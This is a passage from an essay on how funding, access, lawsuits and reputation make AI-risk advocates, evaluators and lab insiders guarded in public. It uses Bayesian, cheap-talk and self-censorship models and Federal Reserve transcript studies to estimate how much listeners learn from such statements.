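Policy groups also have to satisfy the people they advise. A congressional aide has little time to spend on AI and must be able to defend the group's ideas to a member of Congress, who has to defend them to colleagues and voters. If the aide repeats a forecast of human extinction and the member finds it absurd, the aide loses standing and the group may not get another meeting. So the group talks about cyberattacks, biological weapons or competition with China, which the aide can safely repeat.

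In return, the group may see a bill before it is public, supply some of its wording and learn which objections could sink it. For example, in California in 2024, Encode, a small advocacy nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which mainly required transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and Newsom signed it, so the supporters got a law by asking for less. A group can make that kind of compromise and still say publicly that the bill is too weak. It loses candor when it starts describing a weak bill as enough in order to stay welcome.

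The Open Philanthropy staff member who defended its grants also defended quiet work, writing in a personal capacity. They also wrote that, since 2010, their own reasoning had led them to think that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. They were less sure after giving weight to other people's opinions. They wanted people with more confident views to argue for those views loudly and repeatedly, because they saw a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

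But they doubted that public argument alone could achieve much while the evidence was so unclear and AI had caused so few deaths. They credited dozens of people working behind the scenes for years with most of the concrete progress, such as government AI safety institutes, export controls on advanced chips and the labs' own safety policies. Some of these people may be hiding their alarm, as an outsider who saw only their quiet work might conclude, but others may think they can achieve more in private meetings than in public speeches.

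Access also gives critics something to attack. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article thought the network was steering Washington toward speculative dangers and away from present harms. After coverage like that, a fellow who mentions extinction in a meeting may seem to be repeating a donor's opinion, even if the fellow held it before receiving the grant. The donor's reputation then limits what the fellow can say, even if the donor gives no instructions.

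### Evaluators and the labs they test

No law gives METR or any other nonprofit a general right to inspect a lab, and a lab can refuse even a government. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

METR's terms with Anthropic changed quickly during the autumn of 2026. At the start of September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had written the draft, and Anthropic had a chance to edit it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

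| METR's 2026 publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests by METR | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| October, misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions; minor changes to wording and methodology |
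| November, research speed-up | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw only one document in October and didn't have to leave anything out when it published, but in November it learned much more and could publish less of the evidence that mattered to it. To learn more, an evaluator may have to accept limits on what it can prove to the public. Some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

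According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the November assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and Anthropic's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

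Readers can check part of the twofold speed-up that METR reported. METR relied partly on an index of Anthropic's models' scores on many benchmarks, and found that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

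METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was. It found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This conclusion may be the most important one for anyone worried about AI improving itself, but readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz noted.

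Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. This inference is natural but calls for caution, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both quite unsure what to make of it. The redacted evidence persuaded METR that its conclusions were reasonable, but it might not alarm every reader who saw it.

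Anthropic said it had redacted the report to avoid helping rival developers. In late November a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

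The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case for not publishing trade secrets but pointed out that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also thought the company's reasoning strengthened the suspicion that labs put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, but a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so showing it the material carries much less risk of helping a rival than publication would.

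SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot check Anthropic at all, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

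The evidence on METR's conduct is more favorable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's size, questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This criticism did not end the relationship, and three months later Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had ever had. METR also does not seem to have gone looking for an alarming result, since Mowshowitz noted that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

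Even so, readers cannot tell from an evaluator's published criticisms which others it left out. After reading the November assessment, Cotra wrote on her own blog that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's official review was more cautious, though it covered the models of mid-July, not those of November.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a lab as well as the lab understands itself. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Having more evaluators would make it harder for a lab to punish one of them for a harsh finding. But if they all had to accept the same redactions, the public would be little better able to check their findings.

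### Independent researchers

A researcher with no employer and no contract with a lab can publish an opinion without anyone's approval. But many expect to need a job, a grant or an introduction later, and only a few organizations offer these.

In 2024 one commentator in the AI safety community described why people in the field hesitate to criticize the labs. Many enter the field hoping to work at a lab one day, for the influence, the salary or the prestige, and they believe, correctly in the commentator's view, that a lab wouldn't hire someone known as a critic. Strong criticism therefore comes mostly from people who have given up on such a job. The community also hires people for their "good judgment", which is so hard to define that newcomers fear they will seem to lack it if they disagree with the labs or the main funders. The commentator had found it easier to think critically about the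 labs after spending time in London and Washington, away from the San Francisco Bay Area, but admitted that someone who had started in those cities might have had the same experience in reverse.

A researcher who ran a website grading the labs' safety practices disagreed with much of this. Senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about the site, and the researcher was confident that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of labs. The researcher thought that some outspoken groups mostly deserved their bad reputation, and that it had little to do with hostility to critics. The commentator replied that a detailed scorecard threatened the labs less than a challenge to their whole approach would. Both could be right, since each was describing the people they knew. The community may welcome criticism of how a lab carries out its safety policy and still be cool toward someone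 who says the lab should not exist.

Researchers' donors may also own part of a lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of the first funders of work on extinction risk and an early investor in Anthropic. He has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic's first major funding round, had in practice followed a similar policy. Tallinn makes about half of his donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

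Tallinn argues that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, and that his charity is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are worth most. He acknowledged that investing signals approval, which made him hesitate. A critic suggested that it also makes an investor less comfortable attacking the company later, and asked him to publish his doubts about a company before buying its shares. If a grantee persuades governments to halt the most advanced AI work, the shares that help pay for the grantee's research could lose much of their value.

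Public funders can have similar ties to AI companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain at ARIA. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organizations (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She did not allege that Clifford had influenced any grant. But researchers with ARIA funding now have a reason to hesitate before criticizing Anthropic, even if Clifford would never notice.

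### Subpoenas and campaign money

Labs can also put pressure on critics who want nothing from them. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents or testimony from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it.

One was Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the change. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked about SB 53, which Encode was then helping get through the legislature. Encode had three full-time employees. Calvin believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

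OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied publicly that several organizations had begun campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. Kwon thought these were fair questions because Encode had taken Musk's side in court, and he described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation.

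Kwon is right that American courts routinely let the parties to a lawsuit demand documents from outsiders. A rival's hidden funding of a supposedly independent group would also have been relevant, and the public would have had an interest in knowing about it. This explains a question about Encode's donors far better than it explains a demand for its messages about a state safety bill. It is also a weaker explanation for the subpoena to the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had no money from Musk. Johnston said the demand covered the group's conversations with journalists and congressional offices, and that the dispute then made the group hard to insure.

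Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with three employees has to hire a lawyer or spend its own time answering a subpoena, while a large company can easily absorb the cost. Officials and former employees may also write to such a group less freely if they know a lab's lawyers could ask for the messages. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. The subpoenas did not silence Encode. Calvin published his account and SB 53 became law, but any groups that decided to avoid the subject would have left no such record.

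Election money puts pressure on the officials whom policy groups need. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Such spending is lawful, and supporters of regulation can do it too. But a policy group that asks a legislator to sponsor a safety bill is now asking them to risk facing a well-funded opponent, so the group has another reason to propose something mild.

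### Shared funders, friends and employers

The people and groups who speak most freely about AI risk have closer ties to the AI companies than their public statements suggest. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In its late 2025 fundraiser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Tallinn, the Anthropic investor, matched the first $1.6 million of donations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. MIRI, METR and Lightcone are all based in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI and Anthropic.

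MIRI has kept calling for a halt that would hurt the business of a company its donor Tallinn partly owns, and Tallinn has kept funding it. A group whose donor has interests at stake can still speak independently, but only if the donor tolerates being contradicted or the group has enough other money to manage without that donor. MIRI has both for now, but a new group with a single grant may have neither. Habryka has criticized Good Ventures more openly than almost anyone, but Good Ventures had already stopped funding the organization he runs, so his frankness shows little about what its current grantees can say.

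Friendship may be a harder problem than money, because people don't have to disclose most friendships, and friendships can change what people believe as well as what they say. An evaluator who has dinner with lab employees may come to trust them too much, or may hear worries that never reach an official report. A blogger, a grant officer and a safety researcher who all learned about AI risk from the same few people may each believe they reached their own conclusion. If all three give the same warning, the public may be hearing fewer than three independent judgments.

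## What a listener can learn from guarded statements

How much a listener learns from a statement depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. If a company would describe its newest model as carefully tested whether the tests went well or badly, a reader learns nothing about the results from that description, even if it is true. Most guarded speakers let the facts affect what they say at least a little, so their statements carry some information, and we can use basic probability theory to work out how much.

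### Updating on an alarm

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks two possibilities are equally likely has odds of 1 to 1, and someone who is 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1. The listener multiplies the old odds by a number called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if risk is high ÷ chance of the statement if risk is low)

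If the speaker is equally likely to make the statement either way, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays where it was.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. In it, the risk from AI is either high or low, and a listener initially thinks the two are equally likely. Insiders have evidence that is usually right but can mislead them. Each insider may sound an alarm, and anything less, including silence, counts as reassurance.

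If a candid insider warns with probability 0.9 when the risk is high and 0.1 when it is low, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. It would raise a listener's probability that the risk is high from 50% to 90%. Reassurance from the same person would lower it from 50% to 10%.

A disciplined insider has the same evidence but keeps to an agreed line, and warns with probability 0.2 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. The likelihood ratio of reassurance is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, so reassurance lowers the listener's probability that the risk is high only from 50% to 47%. A warning would raise it to 67%, but the listener probably won't hear one even if the risk is high.

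A free outsider needs no permission to speak but has less access to evidence, and sounds the alarm with probability 0.7 or 0.3. A campaigner sounds it almost regardless, with probability 0.9 or 0.8.

| Speaker | Chance of alarm if risk is high / low | Belief in high risk after an alarm | After reassurance | Information conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid insider | 0.9 / 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
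| Disciplined insider | 0.2 / 0.1 | 67% | 47% | 0.014 bits |
| Free outsider | 0.7 / 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| Campaigner | 0.9 / 0.8 | 53% | 33% | 0.014 bits |

A listener learns as little from a campaigner as from a disciplined insider, because speaking freely is useful only if what the speaker says would change with the facts.

Candor also helps insiders who are not worried. Suppose a warning from an outsider who can speak freely raises the listener's estimate of the risk to 70%. Reassurance from a candid insider then lowers it to about 21%, while the same reassurance from an insider who keeps to the company's message lowers it only to about 67%. A company known for message discipline therefore has trouble rebutting a false alarm.

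### What a bit measures

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is high has one bit of uncertainty about it. If the listener's probability is p instead, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

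The information a speaker conveys is the listener's uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty afterward. Here the listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The candid insider moves the listener's probability to either 90% or 10%. Both leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so this insider conveys 0.53 bits. The disciplined insider leaves the listener at 47% in 85% of cases and at 67% in the rest. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.986 bits, so this insider conveys only about 0.014 bits.

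A listener who consults ten disciplined insiders learns about as much as from the one free outsider, and about a quarter as much as from one candid insider. This assumes that the ten speak independently given the truth, meaning that once the level of risk is fixed, one person's statement has no effect on another's. Together they can then convey at most ten times as much as one, or 0.14 bits. The exact figure is about 0.13, because some of what they convey overlaps.

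Shared pressure makes this worse. If a communications department writes one statement and all ten speakers repeat it, together they convey 0.014 bits. A listener who mistook them for independent voices would lower a 50% estimate to 24%, when the repeated statement justifies lowering it only to 47%.

A less extreme case gives a similar result. Suppose a company forbids its staff to raise alarms on half of all subjects, and on the other half each person raises one with probability 0.4 or 0.2. Each person's overall rates are still 0.2 and 0.1. But if all ten people are reassuring, the listener should lower their estimate only to 48%, because the most likely explanation is that the company has forbidden the subject.

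The example assumes that there are only two levels of risk, that the listener starts out thinking them equally likely, and that the listener knows how often each kind of speaker sounds an alarm. It also assumes that disciplined insiders sometimes warn when they are privately calm, perhaps because a lawyer wants the risk on record or because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. If they instead only held back alarms, letting through one in five, they would sound an alarm with probability 0.18 when risk is high and 0.02 when it is low. An alarm would then be as convincing as the candid insider's, moving the listener to 90%, but reassurance would still move the listener only to 46%. The speaker would convey about 0.06 bits. So the finding that guarded reassurance is nearly worthless is more robust than the finding that guarded alarms are weak. An alarm can be more persuasive still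 if the speaker gives something up to raise it, for example by resigning.

### When a listener can correct for softening

If an institute always published half the probability that its staff believed, readers who knew this could double the figure to recover the staff's estimate. Readers can adjust for softened words too, as readers of job references do once they learn that "satisfactory" is faint praise. This works when the softening is known and uniform, so that each private belief still leads to its own wording. The economist Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, calls this kind of softening innocuous because it changes the labels without losing information.

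Listeners cannot recover a speaker's belief by allowing for his caution if different beliefs would lead him to say the same thing. If a spokesman would say that the company takes long-term risks seriously whether he put the chance of catastrophe at one in five or one in a thousand, listeners cannot infer his estimate from that statement. The listener in the worked example knows exactly how disciplined the insider is and fully allows for it, but still learns only 0.014 bits.

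Listeners rarely know how much a speaker has softened a statement. Anthropic's public wording about its research speed-up, "not yet by a factor of 2", would have fit a private estimate of 1.3 as well as it fit the actual one. If a company's lawyers become stricter, readers may mistake the change in tone for a fall in risk. But readers who assume that all calm statements hide alarm will misjudge the insiders who really are calm.

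### Why an interested speaker stays vague

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it, and if others cannot verify it. An executive's general opinion about risk is mostly cheap talk, but a test result that outsiders can reproduce is not.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things. The speaker knows a number, such as how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener hears a message and takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior, the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected mistakes in the proof that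 such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

Suppose a regulator wants restrictions to match the danger exactly and a company wants them 0.05 lower. If the regulator believed exact reports, the company would report 0.65 when the danger was 0.70. The regulator would learn to add 0.05, the company would subtract more, and the regulator could no longer infer the danger from the reports. Ranges can remain informative because reporting the next range down would usually reduce the restrictions by more than the company wants.

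Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 1, all levels are equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. If the company and its listener disagree by only 0.05 about the right restrictions, the most informative equilibrium has just three messages. The company reports "low" for anything below about 0.53, "medium" up to about 0.87 and "high" above that, so "low" covers more than half the scale. If the disagreement reached 0.25, the company could convey nothing.

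Sobel and Crawford showed, under some further assumptions, that the listener does better as the speaker's and listener's preferences become more similar. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible when their interests are identical, and the listener learns nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. This is a good reason to want evaluators who hold no shares in a lab.

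The model assumes that the speaker can lie without penalty, but most guarded speakers try not to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to the models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which speakers can withhold evidence but cannot misstate it. Under those conditions, if everyone knows that a company has test results and it won't publish them, listeners can assume that the results are bad, which gives companies with good results a reason to publish. This pressure weakens when silence has an innocent explanation. Readers cannot safely assume the worst about what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, because some of it may have been useful to rivals.

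### Advisers who protect their reputation

Morris showed that even an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants may hold back and end up conveying nothing, which conflicting interests do not explain.

Morris describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policymaker this, he will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those subjects, she will recommend affirmative action. But the policymaker would then have no reason to believe her recommendation, even if it were sincere.

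In the formal model, a decision-maker consults an adviser twice. Each time, the adviser sees an imperfect signal of the facts and sends one of two messages. The decision-maker then acts, and afterward learns the truth. The decision-maker does not know whether the adviser is honest or biased toward one of the messages. For AI risk, the biased adviser could be someone who calls for restrictions regardless of the evidence.

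Suppose an official is 80% sure that an adviser is honest. The adviser's evidence points the right way three times in four, an honest adviser reports it truthfully, and a zealot always sounds the alarm. Morris's formulas give the official's trust after the first round:

| What the adviser did | Official's trust in the adviser's honesty |
|---|---|
| Sounded an alarm that proved right | 75% |
| Sounded an alarm that proved wrong | 50% |
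| Offered reassurance, right or wrong | 100% |

Because only honest advisers ever offer reassurance, an adviser gains trust by reassuring the official mistakenly and loses it by warning correctly. An honest adviser who cares enough about the second round will therefore play down the danger in the first. The official comes to expect this and ignores the reassurance. The zealot, whom the official would not believe anyway, has less reason to warn. Eventually neither adviser's message depends on the facts. The honest adviser also fails to gain the reputation that playing down the danger was meant to protect, because zealots now play it down too.

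Morris's result depends on several conditions, and they matter for AI:

- The collapse is certain only if the later decisions matter much more than the current one. Saving credibility makes sense for an adviser who expects a bigger decision later, and makes little sense for one who thinks the next decision could be the last that counts.
- The adviser's information must be soft, like an expert's overall judgment. An adviser who can later prove what the evidence showed has a reason to be truthful, so publishing test results helps in a way that publishing opinions does not.
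- The listener must suspect bias in one known direction. If listeners also worry about advisers who always reassure, an honest adviser choosing between two messages can safely tell the truth. With a finer scale of messages, however, statements cluster in the middle, and listeners lose the extreme estimates.
- The adviser must place no value on honesty for its own sake. One who likes telling the truth, even to a listener who won't believe it, is more likely to stand out from the biased ones.

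In the model, concern for reputation can also make a biased adviser give less biased advice, and it helps the decision-maker learn whom to trust. Morris found that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters. A policy group that avoids wild claims to keep its meetings with officials may therefore give them better information than it would if nobody judged it by its record.

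### How a taboo sustains itself

Morris built on an earlier, informal theory by the economist Loury (1994), whose *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* explained how a community can keep an opinion out of public discussion without a censor. The people most loyal to a community's values usually care most about staying in good standing. If the community shuns anyone who says a certain thing, loyal members will avoid saying it even when they think it is true. Most people who still say it will not share the community's values. Listeners are then right, on average, to treat the statement as a sign of disloyalty, which gives loyal members even more reason to keep quiet.

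Loury's main case is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents who hated apartheid doubted that selling would help, but feared that students would take their doubts for indifference. As these presidents gave in, the remaining opponents were increasingly people with no record of supporting the cause. Opposition became a fairly accurate sign of not caring, and the universities never properly debated whether the policy worked. Loury claimed only that many people pursued the policy without examining its effects, not that it was wrong.

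The same pressure can silence people on either side of the argument about AI. In a government office where only eccentrics mention extinction, a sober official who fears it has good reason to talk about cyberattacks instead. Among people who have devoted their careers to preventing extinction, someone who comes to think the danger is small may worry about sounding like a lobbyist for the labs. Loury also argued that when moderates keep quiet to avoid being mistaken for extremists, public debate can become more polarized than people's opinions are. A listener who hears mostly from companies and campaigners may not know how many informed people hold views in between.

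A speaker cannot escape the taboo by declaring good intentions. Loury observed that "some of my best friends are..." once reassured listeners but now warns them that a prejudiced remark is coming. Similarly, when an AI researcher begins "I'm no alarmist, but", listeners expect an alarmist remark.

Loury thought it reasonable for listeners to ask what kind of person would say such a thing, because they cannot check most claims and knowing a speaker's aims helps them guard against manipulation. But this habit weakens the evidence they get from agreement. In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury wrote that under these conditions "apparent consensus can lose its epistemic meaning". If a hundred experts call a risk manageable and any who disagreed would have kept quiet, their number adds little evidence that the risk is manageable.

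### Hidden opinions and sudden shifts

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for stating a view other than one's own because of social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone yet seem inevitable afterward.

In Kuran's model, people choosing which side to support in public consider their reputation and the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. The reputation they get from supporting a side improves as more people join it, and the discomfort grows with the gap between their public and private views. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others who must speak out before that person will.

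Suppose ten engineers all privately think a model is unsafe. The first will say so alone, the second will say so once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. When the first engineer speaks, the other nine follow. But if the second engineer is slightly more timid and waits for two others, the first speaks and nobody follows. An outsider then counts one worried engineer instead of ten, even though all ten still think the model is unsafe.

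Kuran's historical evidence shows how thoroughly hidden opinions can mislead people. The US Central Intelligence Agency judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before his rule ended. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people who had hidden their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

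If AI companies resemble these cases, a few open statements could lead to many more, and even the employees would not expect it. But an outsider cannot use the theory to tell which quiet companies are full of worried people, because Kuran chose revolutions that happened, and content employees look as quiet as frightened ones.

A burst of alarmed statements does not prove that the speakers had been alarmed all along. When more employees spoke out in the autumn of 2026, their colleagues' example may have encouraged them, but new models and incidents had also given them new reasons to worry. Employees who see little danger could also start to sound worried once worry became the norm, much as many of the Shah's supporters moved to Khomeini's side as his victory became more likely. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so a properly anonymous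 staff survey would be better evidence of employees' views than a count of public statements, whether alarmed or reassuring.

### What listeners lose

Guarded statements most obviously leave out probabilities. A minister might delay a new model for a year if the chance of catastrophe were 10% and let it go ahead if the chance were 0.01%. "We take this risk seriously" is consistent with either probability, so the minister has to decide without the most important number. Insiders' estimates may be poor guesses, but a minister who hears them can at least ask where they came from.

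Guarded statements also hide disagreements among insiders. Suppose all ten senior safety researchers at one lab put the risk at 10%, while at another lab five put it at 20% and five put it near zero. The two labs have the same average estimate and agree on the same public statement, but an outsider should want to know what evidence divides the researchers at the second lab. McLean noticed hidden divisions of this kind across the field.

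Listeners are less likely to hear doubts about a company's plan than general warnings. A researcher at a lab can say that advanced AI might kill everyone and still sound loyal, because the company says something similar. The researcher takes a much bigger risk by saying that the company's method for controlling its next model probably won't work. That statement is usually more useful, because the company could change the method and outsiders could ask about it. Loury pointed out that insiders make the most persuasive critics, since they know how the group works and probably want it to succeed, and that groups punish them for this reason.

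When people speak guardedly, they lose common knowledge of how many others share a worry, which makes it harder for them to object together. Private conversations help only a little, because each reveals a few opinions and nobody knows who else has heard them. Anonymous quotations in the press have the same weakness, because worried employees still cannot tell how many of them there are.

### Listeners with private access

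A common defense of guarded speech is that the listeners who matter most don't rely on public statements. Ministers get briefings, board members can question staff, and senators' aides talk informally with researchers. People often speak more freely when no reporter is present. If an insider who is guarded in public is fully candid with a minister, the minister gets all 0.53 bits from the worked example, and the public statement hardly matters.

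This defense is partly right, but it assumes that people are candid in private. In Morris's model, one adviser talks privately to one decision-maker and still holds back, because the decision-maker will remember the advice. A policy analyst who hopes for another meeting with a minister is in the same position, even when no one else is listening.

Private talks also let a speaker tell different people different things. Loury gives the example of an executive who wants bankers to think the company is doing well and union leaders to think it is doing badly. With both groups in the room, each has more reason to believe what the executive says. Similarly, an AI company benefits if investors think its next model will transform the economy and regulators think the model is easy to manage. It can exaggerate less easily in either direction if it has to describe the model to both at once.

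*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that in some settings a listener can be worse off with more speakers or better outside information, because the speakers respond by revealing less. Adding outsiders who can speak freely may therefore not always help, since a lab that expects an outsider to sound the alarm may become more guarded.

Access is also more limited than the defense implies. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted METR report, Anthropic refused, at least at first. Investors, voters, academics and employees of rival labs usually have no access either, and some of them have to make important decisions about AI.

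Even a well-briefed official cannot act alone. A minister who hears a frank estimate in confidence cannot quote it to colleagues who doubt that a law is needed, and those colleagues cannot ask a second expert whether it is right. Even if five ministers have all heard the same warning in private, each may still think the other four would find it absurd.

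## Evidence from climate panels and central bank committees

Nobody can directly measure how much AI insiders hold back, because no one has recorded what they say in private. The US central bank recorded its private discussions and later published them, and climate scientists have published decades of projections that others can check against later measurements. Neither field closely resembles AI safety, but both provide figures on how experts behave when they worry about how they will look.

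### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks all speak at each meeting, but only twelve of the 19 vote. Under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, members first discussed the economy. Greenspan then proposed a rate, the others gave their views, and the committee voted.

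The votes did not record all of the disagreement. For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997. Voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8% of the time, but cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time. These are corrected figures; the original article put voiced disagreement among voters at 28%, and accounts that still use that number greatly exaggerate the gap. Members without a vote objected more often, 19.3% of the time. Meade suggested that voters might let small disagreements pass, think that many dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve, or feel they should support the chairman, who had to defend the decision before Congress.

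Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They reused the tapes but kept typed transcripts. Members believed that no record survived after the minutes were written, and most learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, when a congressional committee was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed that it would publish future ones too. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

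Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the discovery as a natural experiment. They recorded whether each member objected to Greenspan's proposal at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, and compared the meetings before and after members knew that outsiders would read their words. Members objected less often afterward, even after accounting for the state of the economy and the staff's inflation forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage ran the same test on votes, which publishing the transcripts should not have changed because they were already public. They found no effect on votes.

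The raw counts show a less clear pattern. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) used the same data to compare the four years before 1993 with the four years after.

| Dissents by voting members | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors objecting aloud | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents objecting aloud | 31 | 22 |
| Governors voting against | 16 | 2 |
| Regional presidents voting against | 19 | 11 |
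| Members who objected aloud, then voted for Greenspan's rate | 27 | 16 |

Spoken objections fell from about 15% to about 8% of all opinions, but dissenting votes fell more steeply, from 35 to 13. Publication cannot easily explain the fall in votes, so something else, such as new appointments to the committee, may also have made members more agreeable. Swank and colleagues doubt that the decisions had become easier, because the committee changed rates twice as often in the later period. Publication probably discouraged objections, but the before-and-after comparison may overstate how much.

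### Better preparation and less argument

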